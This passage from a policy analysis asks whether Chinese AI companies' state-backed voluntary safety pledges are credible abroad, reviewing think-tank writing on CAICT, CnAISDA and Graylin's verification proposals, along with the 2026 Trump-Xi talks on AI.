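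| *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) | 2024 | No, too early | CAICT's experts help develop policy and legislation | None stated |
| Singer (Carnegie) | January 2025 | Yes, throughout | The industry ministry's backing gives the promises weight in Chinese regulation | Favourable, but only about their weight inside China |
| Singer and colleagues (Carnegie) | June 2025 | Briefly | Beijing probably backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions | None stated; diplomatic reading of CnAISDA |
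| Elmgren and colleagues | October 2025 | Briefly | CnAISDA mostly deals with foreigners, and its relationship with the government is ambiguous | Undecided until companies comply |
| Ding, in ChinAI (George Washington University) | 2026 | No, CAICT's tests | CAICT finds risky models but rarely names them | None stated |
| Graylin, in Graylin and colleagues (Asia Society) | Mid-2026 | No, AI diplomacy | Sceptics are right about Beijing's motives | None stated |
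| Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues (Asia Society) | Mid-2026 | No, safety institutions | Beijing is building a network of evaluators, but a leading one lacks clear legal powers | None stated |
| MIRI | July 2026 | No, statements by officials and scientists | China has signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017 | None stated |
| Lu (Eurasia Group), in DigiChina | July 2026 | No, Xi's speech | It is unclear whether Beijing's shift on safety is "strategic or opportunistic" | None stated |
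| Costigan, in DigiChina | July 2026 | No, Xi's speech and two government initiatives | Beijing is mainly addressing developing countries | None stated |

Some writers outside the United States have dealt with the pledge more directly. Beijing-based Concordia AI has followed it since the first signatures. Colville comes closest of the writers cited here to applying the third reading to the pledge itself, and writes for the China Media Project, which began at the University of Hong Kong. The congressional committee and the American agencies that distrust the signatories based their case on data, censorship and military ties.

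### From the ministry's backing to the companies' conduct

In January 2025, it was too early to tell whether companies would keep their promises, so Singer relied on the pledge's text, its organizers and the AIIA's record to argue that the pledge carried weight inside China.

Singer also hoped the pledge would help diplomacy. Washington and Beijing were making little progress on an agreement about advanced AI, and companies on both sides could put up "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent. Singer wanted this to begin at the Paris summit, but the largest Chinese companies stayed out of the Seoul Commitments.

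By June, Singer was writing about CnAISDA with Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. They were more doubtful about the government's reasons for supporting a safety body and about some of the testing by CnAISDA's members, calling its quality "sometimes unclear".

Singer and colleagues were surprised to find the China Center for Information Industry Development among those members. Like CAICT, it sits under the industry ministry, but it has little to do with AI. It supports industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and does some work for the military industry. They suggest that it may be there to represent industrial development and balance the members who care most about safety. If that's correct, the ministry's presence in a safety organization can reflect either concern for safety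 or a wish to protect industry, and only the first should reassure foreigners.

The June paper also named an "early litmus test" for the World AI Conference in July: how seriously China's leaders engaged with the risks of the most advanced systems, and whether concrete commitments followed. CAICT and its partners released the Commitments Framework there, but when Elmgren and colleagues returned to the subject in October, they treated it as a slightly expanded repeat of the first pledge. They thought the conference panels had introduced many listeners to important ideas, though these were "only words". They now considered developers' compliance the key indicator.

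This apparent change of mind may partly reflect a change of subject, since the later works are mostly about CnAISDA. Singer wrote alone in January and with two co-authors later. The views are the writers' own, as Carnegie takes no institutional positions and the October article appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The October article is also consistent with the January argument, because a pledge can carry weight with Chinese regulators and still go unfulfilled.

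The shift was still reasonable. Knowing who organized a pledge is most useful when there is no other evidence, and by October there were ten months of conduct to examine. But Elmgren and colleagues examined little of it. Their verdict on compliance covered only the Seoul Commitments, not the Chinese pledge, and they didn't mention the companies' July disclosures. They also didn't explain what would count as complying with a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Their test is the right one, but nobody has carried it out yet.

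Sheehan's history of the AIIA is the strongest American support for Singer's January argument, though it predates the pledge and covers work the CAC had requested.

### Capacity without authority

Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to spend two years asking where China's AI safety institute was, because Beijing was assembling a network of laboratories, standards bodies and research institutes with different jobs. China governs semiconductors and quantum technology the same way. In Triolo's account, CnAISDA's lack of staff and budget matters less because its members do the work.

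Triolo describes a rough division of labour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models, which teaches its engineers how such models fail, and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In Beijing, Tsinghua University and a group led by the scientist Zeng Yi study which risks evaluators should test for, including catastrophic ones. Triolo concludes that China's safety community "should now be taken seriously".

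But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand to see a model from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. All five companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. The laboratory also develops and sells models, so it would be judging its competitors. Triolo told a panel at the conference that independent evaluators were needed, and presented this as part of an emerging consensus in the United States.

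Triolo doesn't discuss the pledges, but his evidence should make a foreign customer less likely to doubt that China has people able to test a powerful model. The customer will still have no reason to think that those people tested the model in question.

Ding's work suggests another benefit of state organization. In ChinAI, he credits CAICT's partnership with the AIIA as one reason its safety benchmark gets regular updates, since the alliance brings in companies to take part. An independent Chinese laboratory might struggle to recruit them. If CAICT starts naming the models it tests, the alliance may therefore be more useful to foreigners for getting models tested than for gathering safety pledges.

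### Statements as evidence

MIRI compiled its memo to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. Seven of the twelve entries are statements or agreements by the Chinese government, including its ambassador's warning to the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". In another, from January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The other five entries concern CnAISDA or individual scholars.

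Most of this evidence consists of statements that are easy to make without meaning them. Xi's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons is stronger, because Xi made the commitment publicly to a rival. MIRI's evidence that scientists are worried is also good. Zeng, for example, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, which put him at odds with a government that wants faster development. But the memo contains almost nothing about what Chinese companies do. It also gives June 2025 as the date CnAISDA was founded, though CnAISDA was launched in Paris four months earlier. The memo therefore omits the connection with the summit that makes the diplomatic reading of CnAISDA plausible.

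MIRI left the AI Safety Commitments out of its memo, although they would have suited a list of promising signs. This may be because the memo is about governments and prominent individuals, which would put company pledges outside its scope. MIRI may also have thought the pledges too weak to include, or may not have known about them.

Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, attended the Shanghai conference and writes in DigiChina that officials used careful language that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. A speech could plausibly change companies' conduct this way without a rule, and so could the pledges. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, argues that policymakers in Washington are ready to dismiss Beijing's promises about inclusive AI but aren't the people Beijing is trying to persuade. Leaders of countries without advanced AI laboratories may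 care more about access to the technology.

Costigan doubts that the documents will convince anyone that China would put respect for diversity ahead of its political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is developing a language model from its own data to depend less on Chinese ones, an effort Beijing is unlikely to support. Her point about audiences still matters, because a ministry in Jakarta or a hospital in Brazil may weigh a state-backed pledge differently from an analyst in Washington.

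### "Right about motive but wrong about consequence"

Graylin has considered most carefully whether Beijing's motives should decide the matter. His contribution to the Asia Society's collection describes openings he heard about in Shanghai, including requests to take Chinese companies off American restriction lists and support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

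He sets out the sceptics' case fairly. Each opening would require Washington to give up much more than Beijing. Removing companies from the lists would give them real capability in exchange for goodwill. China's safety agenda centres on controlling information, so working with it could make censorship look like a respectable part of AI safety. Beijing was also reportedly considering restrictions on exports of its own best models, even as it condemned American export controls.

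Graylin accepts this as an account of what Beijing wants. He rejects the conclusion that Washington should therefore refuse. In his view the test of an arrangement is whether it improves on the present situation and creates a "new verification surface", meaning something that outsiders can check and couldn't check before. Three proposals pass:

- a trial removal of a few companies from the lists, on conditions
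- a shared vocabulary for describing AI incidents
- a set of safety tests that both countries recognize

Graylin argues that none of them requires trust. He cites as a precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent dangerous encounters while expecting to remain adversaries.

China's motive can matter less than whether its compliance is monitored. Suppose, using invented figures, that the United States gains 10 from an arrangement if China keeps it and loses 20 if China cheats undetected. Washington should then accept only if it thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to comply. If monitoring exposes cheating early and limits the loss to 2, a likelihood just over one in six is enough, so sceptics and optimists about Beijing could both accept the arrangement.

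This works much better for shared tests than for removing companies from the lists. Removal is legally reversible, as Graylin says, but a company that has spent a year buying advanced chips will keep them, and the models it trained on them, after Washington puts it back on the list. Monitoring would reveal the breach but wouldn't recover the chips or the models, which is the sceptics' point about transferring capability. Graylin limits his proposal to non-sensitive companies, so the argument then depends on whether the two governments could agree which companies those are.

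Graylin doesn't apply his test to the AI Safety Commitments. On their own they would do badly on it, because a signature gives outsiders nothing new to check. The July 2025 disclosures did a little better, and CAICT's planned verification would do better still if foreigners could see the results. If Washington took a signatory off the lists on the condition that outside evaluators could test its models, the company would have something valuable to lose by breaking its word, which the pledge alone doesn't provide. That is close to what Quek calls a reducible cost.

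Graylin takes a similar view of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. No major Western democracy joined. Some think Beijing wants to use it to set standards before the United Nations can, while others think its training and computing programmes would usefully complement the UN's own. He thinks the first group is right about intent and the second about substance, so he prefers observer status to a boycott.

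He worries most about the United States, where he sees no official structure able to run such a technical arrangement and no political coalition that would sustain it. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Both countries have a credibility problem, and a better pledge from CAICT would not solve the American one.

### Have American officials used the pledges?

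Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. The AI measures that American officials described afterward depend on what the two governments do, not on any company keeping its safety pledge.

The first meeting, in Beijing in May, produced a plan for talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups. He thought Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Washington had not issued a similar statement when the Center for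 Strategic and International Studies published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Conservative analysts were wary of the wider US-China relationship. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future engagement would be about "managing tensions, testing commitments, and limiting risks". This is about agreements between the two governments in general, and it would be a stretch to call it a view of the AI Safety Commitments. But it resembles Elmgren and colleagues' position on the pledges, which was to wait and see what China did.

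In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts these talks with Trump's public position. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

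ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced an agreement on a channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked the UN Security Council that week for more ambitious measures, including systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments. Such systems could eventually help foreigners judge Chinese companies' promises, but they weren't among the summit's announced results.

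Bessent came closest to the subject of the pledges on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries would share testing methods in the new dialogue, and a reprint, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes Bessent as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The second of the six commitments covers such testing, so CAICT would be a natural participant on the Chinese side, though the reports don't name the participants.

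At the Shenzhen meeting a week later, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he called Chinese models that attackers use "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that Monday. Trump rejected global regulation of AI as Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to a Euronews headline (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

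Bessent relies on American technology and export controls to defend against Chinese models. He may know about the pledges and consider them useful, but nothing in his reported remarks suggests that he relies on them. The administration does not object to voluntary promises in general, since Trump signed one with American companies in September.

Graylin wrote before the September summit, so these events also offer a partial check on his proposals. The incident channel could lead to the shared vocabulary he wanted, and the exchange of testing methods could be a first step towards tests that both countries recognize. Both are still far short of what he proposed. Washington moved in the opposite direction on the third area, access to technology.

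### What the other authors' silence means

No work in the table directly answers whether state organization makes the pledges more credible abroad. Singer says what the ministry's backing adds inside China, which answers half the question. Elmgren and colleagues propose a way to judge the companies that would work equally well for a pledge with no state involvement. Singer wrote or co-wrote all three works that discuss the pledge, so they represent one developing view and can't show what American analysts as a group believe.

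The remaining authors have different reasons for not mentioning the voluntary pledge. Three of the works came out before December 2024. Ding was reporting on test results, and most of those writing in July 2026 were responding to a speech by Xi or to a conference. An author who leaves the pledge out of an article on chips and diplomacy may think it worthless or promising, or may never have read it.

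The table also leaves out RAND, the Center for a New American Security, the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, whose analysts may have written about the pledges. Some of the most sceptical analysts of China work at such places, so the omissions could make American opinion look more open-minded than it is.

An author who doubts Beijing's motives does not necessarily support the diplomatic reading of the pledges. Graylin doubts those motives but still wants joint testing. Lu raises the possibility of opportunism but also sees an opening for talks on safety. Their views of Chinese diplomacy are compatible with several opinions about whether Alibaba tests its models.
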